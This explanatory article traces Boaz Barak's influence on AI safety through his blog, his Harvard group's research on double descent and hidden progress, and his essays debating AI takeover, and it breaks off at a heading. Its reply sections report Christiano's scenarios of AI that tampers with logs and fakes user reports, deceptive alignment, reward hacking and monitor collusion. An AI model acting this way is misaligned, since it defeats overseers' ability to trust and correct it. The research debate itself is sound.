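# Boaz Barak's influence on AI safety through his blog, his students and his Harvard course

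## How Barak and his Harvard group moved from complexity theory to deep learning

Boaz Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard University and a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He built his reputation in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do efficiently. The field includes cryptography and complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a problem requires. Since about 2018 he has also worked on deep learning, and more recently on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend.

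Barak may have drawn other theorists and students into AI safety through his essays on the blog Windows on Theory, the students and coauthors around Harvard's Machine Learning Foundations group, and a graduate course on AI safety that he first taught in autumn 2025. The extent of this influence is hard to establish, because former students take jobs for many reasons and much of what he and they published is about machine learning but not safety.

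### From cryptography to OpenAI

Barak received his doctorate from the Weizmann Institute in 2004, under the cryptographer Oded Goldreich, with a thesis on "non-black-box" techniques. Cryptographers had usually proved a protocol secure by treating the attacker's program as a sealed box, which the proof may run but not open. Barak found that a proof that uses the attacker's code can overcome limits of the sealed-box method, and his 2001 paper on this later won a test-of-time award. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he joined the Princeton faculty in 2005, moved to Microsoft Research New England in 2010 and left in January 2016. He has been at Harvard since. His papers from the Princeton and Microsoft years range from algorithms for the Unique Games problem, a central puzzle of complexity theory, to a protocol for checking that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design.

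A theorist in this tradition expects a proof that an algorithm finishes within a certain number of steps on every input, for example, or that anyone who breaks a cipher could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. Deep learning comes with no such proof. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. The network then tends to work on new examples too, for reasons that theory has only partly explained.

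That gap attracted some theorists. In *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019), a post on Windows on Theory, Barak listed what he found unexplained about deep learning and admitted that he had started looking at it only the year before. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton ran a year-long program on the mathematics of machine learning in 2019–20, according to the Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *Establishing a Theoretical Understanding of Machine Learning*. Theorists were moving toward the subject anyway, which weakens any claim that Barak in particular brought them there.

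His own move to deep learning was gradual. By 2015 he had applied sum-of-squares methods, which theorists use for optimization problems, to dictionary learning, the task of recovering the basic patterns that combine to form a dataset. His first papers on neural networks came out in 2019, but he kept publishing on quantum computing and was still teaching cryptography in autumn 2021. His listed talks on alignment begin with one at an OpenAI workshop in February 2023.

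Barak joined OpenAI in January 2024. In *'Hyped Just About Right'*, published in *The Harvard Crimson*, Duffy counted him among the computer science professors whom industry was drawing away, though he took leave rather than resigning. His work at OpenAI includes safety papers such as "Deliberative Alignment". Since autumn 2025 he has divided his time between OpenAI and Harvard as a Catalyst Professor, a part-time post that Harvard created in 2024 so that senior faculty could keep teaching while working in industry. In the Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026), Barak said he valued the chance to combine the two perspectives and to use what he learns to teach AI safety.

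### A blog for theorists

Theorists at Microsoft Research's Silicon Valley laboratory started Windows on Theory, a blog whose name alludes to Microsoft. One of them, Omer Reingold, published the first post on February 14, 2012, and the founders later invited colleagues from other Microsoft labs, including Barak. In *New Theory Blog Sets Sail*, Microsoft's announcement of the blog, Reingold said the idea came from wanting to hear what the theorists he worked with thought was important. He expected at least ten editors to post within a couple of months.

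The founders of Windows on Theory wrote it for their own profession. In their original statement of purpose, which is still on the site, they described theory blogs as "a new kind of conference and its business meeting", needed because the field had grown too wide for its traditional conferences to hold it together. The early posts fit that description. Reingold gave a short proof that no fixed procedure can extract reliably random bits from a certain kind of flawed random source, argued that privacy in databases is a social choice, and wrote about the mathematician Endre Szemerédi's Abel Prize. Later the blog ran a series of "research-life stories", in which theorists told anecdotes from their careers. Barak's posts from this period include a 2012 essay on how much evidence there is for unproved conjectures in complexity theory.

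Microsoft closed the Silicon Valley lab in September 2014, and the blog's founders scattered. Barak now largely maintains the blog himself. When he began publishing essays on AI there, he was writing for theorists whom other people had helped attract with posts on quite different subjects.

### The Machine Learning Foundations group

Accounts of who founded the Harvard group differ slightly. Gal Kaplun, who wrote his doctorate under Barak, says on his page that he and some "fellow Machine Learning enthusiasts" founded it. The Kempner Institute, Harvard's institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, credits Barak with founding the group and describes him as its co-leader. Kaplun does not name the other enthusiasts, so both accounts can be true if Barak was one of them.

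The Harvard Machine Learning Foundations Group lists eight faculty members in its recruiting notice, from computer science, electrical engineering, applied mathematics and statistics, so it is not Barak's own laboratory. It describes itself as a mix of machine learning practitioners, theoretical computer scientists, statisticians and neuroscientists, and tells applicants for graduate study in computer science to mark both "Machine Learning" and "Theory of Computation" as interests. An older roster on the site lists twenty doctoral students as current members. Barak's home page includes six of them among his present and former advisees, meaning doctoral students he supervised alone or jointly. The other fourteen may have learned a great deal from him, but belonging to the group is not evidence that they did.

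The group also started a research seminar, which it now runs with Harvard's Kempner Institute as the Kempner Seminar Series, with speakers on neuroscience as well as machine learning. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged $500 million in December 2021 to found the institute. Barak is associate faculty there and sits on its steering committee, and Sham Kakade, another of the group's faculty, co-directs it. In September 2026 the group was still holding a weekly reading group at the institute.

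### Deep Double Descent

The group's best-known early result is *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), a paper on why very large networks do not fail in the way statistics textbooks predict. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020. Three of Barak's advisees (Preetum Nakkiran, Gal Kaplun and Yamini Bansal) wrote it with Barak, the undergraduate Tristan Yang and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Nakkiran did part of the work as an intern with Sutskever. Barak joined OpenAI four years later, but the shared paper is not evidence that the collaboration led to his move.

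The textbook worry is overfitting. A model with too few parameters misses the pattern in its training data; one with too many fits the accidents of the data as well, and then does badly on new examples. Its error on new examples, the test error, should therefore fall and then rise as the model grows. The authors explained what happens instead in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), a version for Windows on Theory, where Barak added that he did not usually advertise his own papers. Their illustration is a set of noisy points scattered around a cubic curve:

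1. A straight line has too few parameters and misses most of the points. A cubic fits well. Up to here, more parameters help.
2. As the degree of the polynomial rises further, the fit to new points gets worse. It is terrible once the degree is just high enough to pass through every training point, a place that researchers call the interpolation threshold.
3. At degree 1,000 a great many curves pass through all the points. Gradient descent, the standard training method, picks out one that stays close to the original cubic, and the error comes down again.

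The authors suspect that at the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it through every noisy point distorts its overall shape. Past the threshold, many models fit, some of them good, and training somehow finds a good one. A reader soon pointed out in the comments that the degree-1,000 curve depended heavily on how the authors had scaled their polynomials. They reran the example with the reader's scaling and agreed that the curve then overfits too, though in localized spikes that do less damage than the large swings near the threshold.

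None of this was new in itself. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had named double descent in 2018 and shown it in decision trees and small networks. The Harvard paper added a large set of experiments on modern networks, along with a definition intended to predict where the peak falls. Counting parameters is too crude for that, since the same network can fit more data if it trains for longer. So the authors defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples on which it still gets almost everything right:

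EMC(T) = max { n : E[ Error_S(T(S)) ] ≤ ε }

Here S is a random training set of n examples, T(S) is the model the procedure produces from it, Error_S is that model's error on S, E is the average over random training sets, and ε is a small tolerance, which they set at 0.1. They hypothesize that if the effective model complexity is well below or well above the actual training set size, making the procedure more powerful lowers test error. If the two are about equal, more power may raise it. They acknowledged that the hypothesis is informal, since they had no principled way to choose ε and no exact meaning for "well below" or "well above".

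The main experiment used ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers gave each training image a 15% chance of carrying a wrong label and trained versions of the network, from very narrow to standard width, for 4,000 passes over the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where the network could just fit its training set, and fell again. In large networks, test error also fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. With clean labels on CIFAR-10, the peak flattened into a plateau, but there was still a peak on the harder CIFAR-100 collection without label noise.

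Their oddest finding was that adding training data can make a model worse. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so adding examples moves the peak in test error toward larger models, and a model that was past the peak can end up at it. In German-to-English translation, some mid-sized models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. The paper's experiments show that two statements a theorist might hope to prove are false in general. One is that if training works for a network of some width, it works at least as well for a slightly wider one. The other is that one more example never hurts.

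The paper acknowledges a large caveat. Many of these effects vanish with early stopping, which means halting training at the best moment. In the translation experiment, more data always helped when early stopping was used.

Jeffares and van der Schaar develop that caveat in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). They point out that practitioners do use early stopping and other forms of regularization (restraints on how closely a model fits its data), and that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They still credit double descent with making researchers rethink memorization and overfitting. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) disputes that the phenomenon is mysterious, because physicists' models had produced the curve about three decades before Belkin's paper and simple linear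 models show it too.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026) reproduced the peak in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, using CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and then made every training label random. With ten classes and random labels, the best possible prediction gives each class a 10% chance, for a loss of 2.303. Single networks near the threshold averaged a loss of 8.659, which means they were confidently wrong. Averaging the predictions of many networks, sampled by a noisier training method, brought the loss back to 2.303. This fits the 2019 intuition of a single fragile solution at the threshold, though Cheng and Spiegel say the full reason for double descent is not well understood.

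The second descent also doesn't always bring the error below its earlier minimum. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures. Their error falls after the peak but levels off above its earlier minimum, because the largest models drift toward memorizing their training images. Large models with early stopping did best. Taking these papers together, I think the lasting use of double descent has been as a test that any theory of deep learning has to pass, rather than as a guide to building large models.

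*Deep Double Descent* is about generalization, meaning how well a model does on data it was not trained on. It is not about safety, but safety researchers read it. Evan Hubinger summarized it on the day of its release for the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. In his post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, he called double descent "one of the most interesting and surprising recent results" in the study of modern machine learning.

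## How Windows on Theory brought AI safety arguments to theorists

Barak publishes his AI essays on Windows on Theory and copies many of them to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate over AI safety. Readers who subscribed to the blog for its cryptography posts get his arguments in a theorist's terms, and people who work on safety reply on the forum, usually at greater length. He wrote two of the most discussed essays with coauthors, one with Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student at Harvard, and the other with Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who also writes a widely read blog.

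### The argument against "3-dimensional chess"

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak's November 2022 essay with Edelman, is about loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own and overpower humanity. Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science, but doubted that it would prevail through "3-dimensional chess", their phrase for strategies too intricate for people to follow.

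Much of their argument depends on how they define a goal. An agent has goal X if, looking back over its actions, the simplest explanation is that it was trying to achieve X. A goal is long-term if pursuing it takes planning over long periods and around many other agents, on the scale of a plot to take over the world. Winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge and writing software to a specification are short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. Raising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal. An AI with short-term goals can still act in the world, for instance by driving a car or trading shares.

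Loss of control then needs two hypotheses to be true. One is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, which the essay grants for the sake of argument. The other, which it disputes, is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. Without that, the rogue AI faces people who have strong short-term AIs of their own. Barak and Edelman picture two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an edge. They give six reasons:

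1. Skill at processing information pays off less as the horizon grows. Elaborate weather models beat simple rules a few days ahead, but far enough out nothing beats the seasonal average. As evidence from human careers, the essay cites Swedish army tests, on which the heads of large companies averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much.
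2. Engineers may be able to extract short-term modules from a long-term system and keep most of its power.
3. Performance seems to follow "scaling laws", regular curves that relate it to data and computing power. An AI that rewrites its own code would still run into the limits of its hardware.
4. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, gets harder as the reward recedes. If each step carries a probability p of a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is (1 − p)^H. With p at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.
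5. Developers will therefore train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. Little learning will happen on the job, because a worker reads perhaps 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year and a model trains on a trillion. The essay equates that to 5 million years of reading, though its own figures give 500,000.
6. A long-term goal will not reliably emerge from short-term training unless it is correlated with the training objective. A language model could make its later predictions easy by repeating "blah" forever, taking a loss on the first few. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

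They conclude that researchers should put more effort into powerful AIs restricted to short horizons, and use them to monitor and control other AIs. The same tools could protect computer systems from human attackers, so the work would be useful even if no AI ever went rogue.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist by training who had led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote the most detailed reply on LessWrong. He agreed that AI's advantage would lie in short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on them could gain time. But he thought AI systems could develop long-term goals even if nobody wanted a long-term planner.

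Suppose a company has an AI write its code. The company can grade the code by reading it, or by running it and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running it works better, so competition pushes companies to grade that way, but doing so also rewards code that hides faults, alters logs or fakes user reports. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would later catch. In the second case, the company has trained a system that plans around discoveries weeks away. Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under the methods of the time.

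He also raised deceptive alignment. If an AI picks up almost any long-term goal during training, it has a reason to score well, since a poor score would lead the training process to change that goal. Good scores are therefore no evidence of which goal it has. He estimated a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that simple fixes would not solve.

Edelman, posting as benedelman, replied that the tampering story requires companies to ignore a danger to their own profits, much like keeping a dishonest employee. Another commenter thought companies would train away the symptoms they could see without fixing the cause. Edelman found deceptive alignment plausible but said it would have to happen "all the time" to refute the essay. That reply defends the disputed hypothesis as worded, but it does much less to defend the essay's plan to use short-term AIs as guards. Christiano argued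 that if people cannot tell an honest guard from a deceptive one, the guards may join the other side, and occasional deception is enough to cause that problem.

Edelman, speaking only for himself, agreed that extracting short-term modules would probably be extremely hard and that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". Christiano had objected that boards choose executives for many qualities besides test scores, which lowers their average score even if intelligence helps a great deal.

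Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, disputed the analogy with weather. She argued that a chaotic system such as the atmosphere wanders within fixed bounds, so a forecast eventually loses all value, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, and a better planner could keep gaining from that growth. Barak replied that a simple rule best captures the predictable part of such a trend and that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. There are theorems to this effect in the analysis of Boolean functions (functions from strings of bits to a single bit). His reply would explain why simple forecasts last longest, but it does not refute Kosoy's claim that a better planner could keep gaining.

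Readers of Windows on Theory objected on other grounds. One said that an AI needs to find only one winning long-range strategy, so the authors would have to rule out every such strategy. Another pointed to long-term programs in science, such as Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually completed.

Christiano and Barak also disagreed about how much certainty to ask for. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 10–20% and considered that ample reason to work on it. He could accept a 75% chance that the problem he described would not arise, but not a 99% chance. Barak replied that he disliked assigning probabilities to such events and doubted there was a meaningful difference between 75% and 90%.

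### The long-horizon premise in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. This counts against the essay's fourth and fifth reasons. In 2022 Barak and Edelman could write that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. The formula (1 − p)^H still holds, but p, the chance of a fatal mistake at each step, is not fixed. A model that knows a great deal from pretraining makes fewer such mistakes, and an agent that notices an error can go back and fix it.

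The central claim has held up better, partly because of how the essay defines its terms. Under its definition, a day of programming that ends with tests is a short-term goal, however many steps it takes. No one yet knows whether an AI would run a company for ten years better than a well-advised human, because capable agents have not existed long enough. The boundary between short-term and long-term goals has also become harder to apply. An agent that works unsupervised for a day has time to tamper with its own evaluation, which was Christiano's worry. In October 2026, part of a lecture in Barak's course covered reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure used to grade it.

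### Five worlds, on Impagliazzo's model

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to the major open questions in his field. In Algorithmica, computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In Heuristica, such problems can be hard, but hard examples are difficult to find. In Pessiland, hard examples are plentiful, but there is still no cryptography. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and make basic encryption possible. Cryptomania also has public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate in secret.

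Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format in *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023). Their scenarios differ in whether AI progress stalls, whether civilization remains recognizable if progress continues, and whether people fare well or badly.

| World | What happens | What regulation could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls because of cost or politics, as with nuclear power | Little that matters |
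| Futurama | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution, mostly for the better, with AI still a tool | Spread access, limit concentrated power, require trials as for drugs |
| AI-Dystopia | The same technology brings surveillance, mass job losses and a tiny rich elite | The same rules, as a way of preventing this |
| Singularia | AIs improve themselves without human help and treat people kindly | Nothing, except perhaps speed things up |
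| Paperclipalypse | Self-improving AIs wipe out humanity through hostility or indifference | Nothing, short of a worldwide ban enforced by armies |

Aaronson and Barak acknowledged that the analogy is loose. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures, and we already live in one of them without knowing which. A proof that one-way functions exist would rule out three of them. No single discovery could do that for the AI worlds, which depend on laws and politics as well as technology, and society could move from one to another. One LessWrong user complained that the list of outcomes gives AI researchers little to work with. But the list does help explain why people talk past each other. A commenter on Aaronson's blog observed that one camp in AI safety worries about Futurama turning into AI-Dystopia, while the other worries about getting Paperclipalypse instead of Singularia.

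Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, objected to picturing an AI with one strong and oddly specific goal. He wrote that a mind with a thousand desires would be just as deadly if some of them could never be satisfied and none involved human happiness. Barak answered in the comments that a thousand such goals are much the same as one. He mainly disagreed about whether an AI would want to use up everything in reach. People have learned to conserve species partly because they cannot foresee what they will need, and he expected an AI to be cautious for the same reason. But uncertainty about the future gives an AI a reason to keep some options open, which it could do by storing human DNA rather than leaving people in charge of the planet.

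The essay also argued that one might focus on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse is, because ordinary regulation could at best delay it. This argument is weak because, if only drastic measures would work, a government needs to know how likely the scenario is before deciding whether to take them.

The names spread beyond the two blogs. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) invited forecasts on the scenarios, to be settled in 2050. At one point in 2025, with 245 participants, Futurama led with 30.6%, followed by AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's widely read blog, presented the exercise in January 2024, according to the entry *Boaz Barak* in an online index of the blog. LessWrong's wiki page *AI-Fizzle* credits the essay with coining that term.

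### From short horizons to compliance

Barak's *Thoughts on AI safety* (April 2023) grew out of a three-hour lecture in his deep learning course. It covers unfair bail decisions, flash crashes, job losses and misuse as well as rogue AI. Barak argues that a language model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining on text. Anthropic, for example, had trained one model on about 10¹¹ tokens and then refined it with only about 10⁵ human judgments. In his view, pretraining produces an imitation of all humanity, an "intelligence engine" with no goals of its own, on which people can build many different agents. Some will be harmful, he argues, but defenders will have the same engine. Labs have since put far more of their training effort into reinforcement learning, which weakens his premise that intelligence comes mostly from pretraining.

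The part closest to theoretical computer science is about checking. Barak borrowed a rule from the machine learning researcher Zico Kolter. Let V be the time it takes to verify a model's answer, G the time to produce an answer yourself, and p the probability that the model is right. If you always check, and do the work yourself when the check fails, your expected time is V + (1 − p)G. That beats G whenever

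V < pG

so even an unreliable model is useful if checking is cheap. Barak connected this to probabilistically checkable proofs, which let a weak computer verify the work of a much stronger one. He also said where the analogy fails. In theory a verifier can make the chance of error shrink exponentially by working longer, and nobody knew how to do that for AI systems.

By January 2025 Barak had spent a year at OpenAI and expected "AGI level" capabilities, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, within two to four years. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) no longer relies on restricting AI to short horizons. Barak assumes that many parties will deploy powerful agents, and he warns that neither market pressure nor an automated "AI scientist" will make them safe in time. He notes that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate a hundredfold, and that AI developers will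 not have that long. He also expects no pause between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level research and the wide use of powerful agents, so he wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety throughout.

Barak's new idea is that alignment should aim for an AI that follows a detailed specification to the letter where it is clear, and elsewhere does what ordinary people would consider reasonable, much as a jury might. He does not want an AI that loves humanity and works out the consequences for itself. He accepts that the AI he proposes would never act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false and did not pass it on as an attack. Humans would still decide when to break the rules.

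Two of the other points revise the 2022 essay. Barak and Edelman had complained that the field neglected prevention, but Barak now ranks detection above prevention because someone who wants a weapon needs to get past a model's refusals only once but has to escape monitoring every time. They had also welcomed the growing investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. By 2025 Barak considered interpretability useful for diagnosis but not necessary for alignment.

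As in his earlier essays, Barak relies on a balance of power. He argues that humanity can live with an unaligned superintelligence as long as aligned ones command more resources, just as the world lives with North Korea. Christiano's old objection applies fully here, because the argument works only if most of the powerful AIs are aligned, and a flaw in common training methods could affect nearly all of them at once. A reader of Windows on Theory also objected that technology seems to increase the number of people one malicious person can kill. Barak replied that aligned AIs would find the dangerous inventions first and leave time to prepare.

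"Machines of Faithful Obedience" (June 2025) assumes that the technical problem can be solved and examines what could still go wrong when AIs do as they are told. Obedient AI makes it more important who gives the orders, and *Six Thoughts* had already conceded that someone could write a specification that amounts to "do maximum harm". Barak's 2026 essays include "The state of AI safety in four fake graphs" and, in July, "It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?", which is based on a conference talk. In the July essay he still thinks a golden age is quite possible, but he assumes that things have gone badly and looks for the reasons, whereas in 2022 he had asked the people who feared disaster to justify their premises.

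### Who read the essays, and who was there already

A March 2026 list of Barak's LessWrong posts has 18 entries. Their median score, which counts readers' votes weighted by their standing on the forum, is 50. The chess essay drew the most comments, 97, and its score of 134 was second only to the 138 for a joint post on OpenAI's research. These numbers are respectable, but most of the voters already follow AI safety. On Windows on Theory, the chess essay got four comments, *Six Thoughts* five and *Thoughts on AI safety* none. *5 worlds of AI* (2023) was only a short notice sending readers to Aaronson's blog, where the post got 147 comments. In one of them, the quantum physicist John Preskill asked about the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Many theorists may read without commenting, so the low counts on Windows on Theory do not prove that the essays had no effect.

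No theorist seems to have publicly credited the blog with changing their mind. Aaronson comes closest, but he credits other people. In his 2025 post "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", which recommends Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same title, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update". He had begun a leave at OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to work on the theory of AI safety, months before the chess essay appeared. That essay places itself in the camp Aaronson had named "Reform AI Alignment", so at that stage some of the influence ran from Aaronson to Barak.

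Christiano had moved into AI safety even earlier, and his work there did not depend on Windows on Theory. He wrote a paper on quantum money with Aaronson in 2012, and by 2017 he was at OpenAI, helping to develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, where theorists could work on alignment as a mathematical problem.

Barak contributed to one of the other routes by helping to organize a 2024–25 program on language models at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, where theorists gather for months at a time. Algorithmic Learning Theory's biography *Boaz Barak* also lists him on the institute's scientific advisory board. As one of several organizers, he may deserve some credit for theorists' becoming interested in safety there, whether or not they had read his blog.

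## What his students and coauthors worked on, and who moved into safety

The table covers six people who wrote papers with Barak or belonged to the Machine Learning Foundations group. Two of them have jobs in AI safety, and Barak lists neither as his student.

| Person | Relation to Barak | Joint work | Latest confirmed post | Safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Edelman | Coauthor and group member; former student of Sham Kakade | Four papers and the 2022 essay on AI takeover | Agent Security Lead, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Yes |
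| Yonadav Shavit | Group member, not an advisee | None | National security policy staff, OpenAI | Yes, in policy |
| Gal Kaplun | Advisee | Six papers, including *Deep Double Descent* | Head of a research group, Mobileye | No sign of it |
| Preetum Nakkiran | Advisee, jointly with Madhu Sudan | Four papers, including *Deep Double Descent* | Research scientist, Apple | No |
| Yamini Bansal | Advisee, jointly with David Cox | Three papers, including *Deep Double Descent* | None confirmed | Unknown |
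| Nikhil Vyas | Postdoc, shared with other groups | Three papers | Researcher, OpenAI | No sign of it |

The paper counts come from Barak's April 2025 CV. Kaplun's job is less certain than most, because the only evidence is an undated, archived copy of his homepage. He worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, before his doctorate and returned afterwards. Harvard SEAS's *Yamini Bansal* gives only the year of her doctorate, 2021.

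Nakkiran has reportedly moved to Mirendil, a startup founded by two former Anthropic researchers, but his known pages do not confirm it. His homepage, *Preetum Nakkiran*, listed him at Apple in September 2025, and the Belkin Lab in San Diego, where he was once a postdoc, still listed him at Apple in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026), Mirendil wants to sell recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so a job there would not in itself be safety work.

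Vyas comes closest to being a theorist who changed fields while working with Barak. He finished a doctorate in complexity theory at MIT in 2022, then took a postdoc shared between Barak's group and two others, according to Harvard SEAS's *Nikhil Vyas*. He now works at OpenAI, as Barak does, but he describes his recent research as optimization, or finding better ways to train neural networks.

### The parity problem

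Edelman's path to safety started in theory. With Barak, Kakade and three others he studied why a neural network sometimes seems to learn nothing for a long time and then succeeds all at once. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), they used a puzzle that complexity theorists know well. Take a string of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Someone secretly chooses a set S of k positions and labels every string with the product of the bits at those positions:

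y = ∏ x_i, over all i in S

The label, called the parity, is +1 if an even number of the chosen bits are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. The learner gets random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings, which amounts to finding S, the set of chosen bits.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate sets. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about twenty examples usually contain enough information to identify the right one. Finding it is hard because a learner who has only two of the three positions right predicts the label correctly half the time, the same as a learner who has all three wrong.

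Any method that learns from noisy averages over the data, such as gradient descent, needs a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k. An algebraic shortcut works when every label is correct but fails with even a little noise. Cryptographers believe the noisy problem is hard enough to base encryption on, and Barak coauthored a 2010 paper on such schemes.

Neural networks solved the puzzle anyway, in about as few steps as the theory allows. The researchers trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits, with k from 2 to 4, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights slightly after each small batch of examples. With a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded in at least a fifth of its runs within 100,000 steps. In most of them, as in runs on 50-bit strings with k = 3, the error stayed near 50% for a long stretch and then dropped quickly.

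None of a million runs succeeded early, whereas a few would have if the network had been trying sets at random until it hit the right one. The time to success also depended mainly on the random weights a network started with, and much less on which examples it saw.

For simple networks, the authors could work out what happens instead:

1. At the start, the weights have nothing to do with S. But the average push that training gives to a weight is slightly different for the k relevant positions than for the rest. The authors call this difference a Fourier gap.
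2. The gap is small. In one case they analyze, it is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), so it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples to tell it from noise.
3. Update after update, the relevant weights pull away from the others.
4. The answer depends on all k positions at once, so the network does little better than guessing until those weights stand out clearly. Then the error collapses.

For an idealized network and k of at least 3, they proved that the error stays at 49% or higher for nearly all the time before success. They also found that during this plateau, the largest change in any single weight since training began rose steadily, while the loss, the score that training is meant to reduce, stayed flat. This weight measure behaved differently when they trained on noise instead.

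The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. The main theorem for ordinary networks requires an even k, a special choice of starting weights and enormous batches, but many of the networks in the experiments learned from one example at a time. The paper is machine learning theory rather than safety research, and its authors wrote that they saw no direct societal impacts.

### Whether hidden progress can give warning

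Safety researchers care about sudden abilities because a model could go from useless to competent at something dangerous between one test and the next. Testing for the ability itself would then give no warning, but a measurement that rises before the ability appears would.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) used the idea from Barak and colleagues to look for metrics that come before a sudden change, are causally linked to it and vary more smoothly. Grokking occurs when a network fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only much later. The researchers analyzed a network that had learned clock arithmetic and found that it used trigonometric identities. They could then trace how this method had formed gradually during training while the test score barely moved. The score jumped only later, as the network lost its memorized answers.

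They had to understand the finished network before they could build the measure. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, researchers usually work out the mechanism at the end of training, then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. That helps explain an ability that has already appeared but is a poor way to forecast one that nobody has seen.

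*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) calls these transitions vital for AI safety and criticizes existing progress measures for working on only one task each. It proposes a general measure based on how neurons jointly carry information, with preliminary evidence that it tracks the cause of the transition. The measure from the parity paper doesn't transfer easily either, because a large language model acquires many abilities at once and the size of its largest weight change would not show which one was about to appear.

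*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that some jumps are partly due to how a task is scored. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. As the success rate per step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. A finer score would fix that, but it would not remove the jump in the parity problem, where the loss itself is flat. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits Barak and colleagues with introducing the concept, which is probably the group's clearest contribution to a question that safety researchers ask.

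### Safety becomes a stated aim

In 2023 Barak, Kakade and Sitan Chen, another member of the group's faculty, won a grant for "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term". The money came from a program on safe learning systems that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked philanthropies that had long funded AI safety. NSF announced $10.9 million in all. Mallon, writing for a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that 11 projects shared it, an average of about $1 million each. NSF did not announce Harvard's share.

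Several of the other winners proposed work on robots, vehicles or power grids. The Harvard team proposed developing mathematical assurances that generative systems such as ChatGPT will behave as intended, along with checks and fail-safes. Barak was thus leading work labeled as safety research before he joined OpenAI.

The group's papers were also shifting toward safety. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider natural, no watermark on AI output can withstand every attacker willing to accept a slight loss of quality.

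### What a model could know but doesn't

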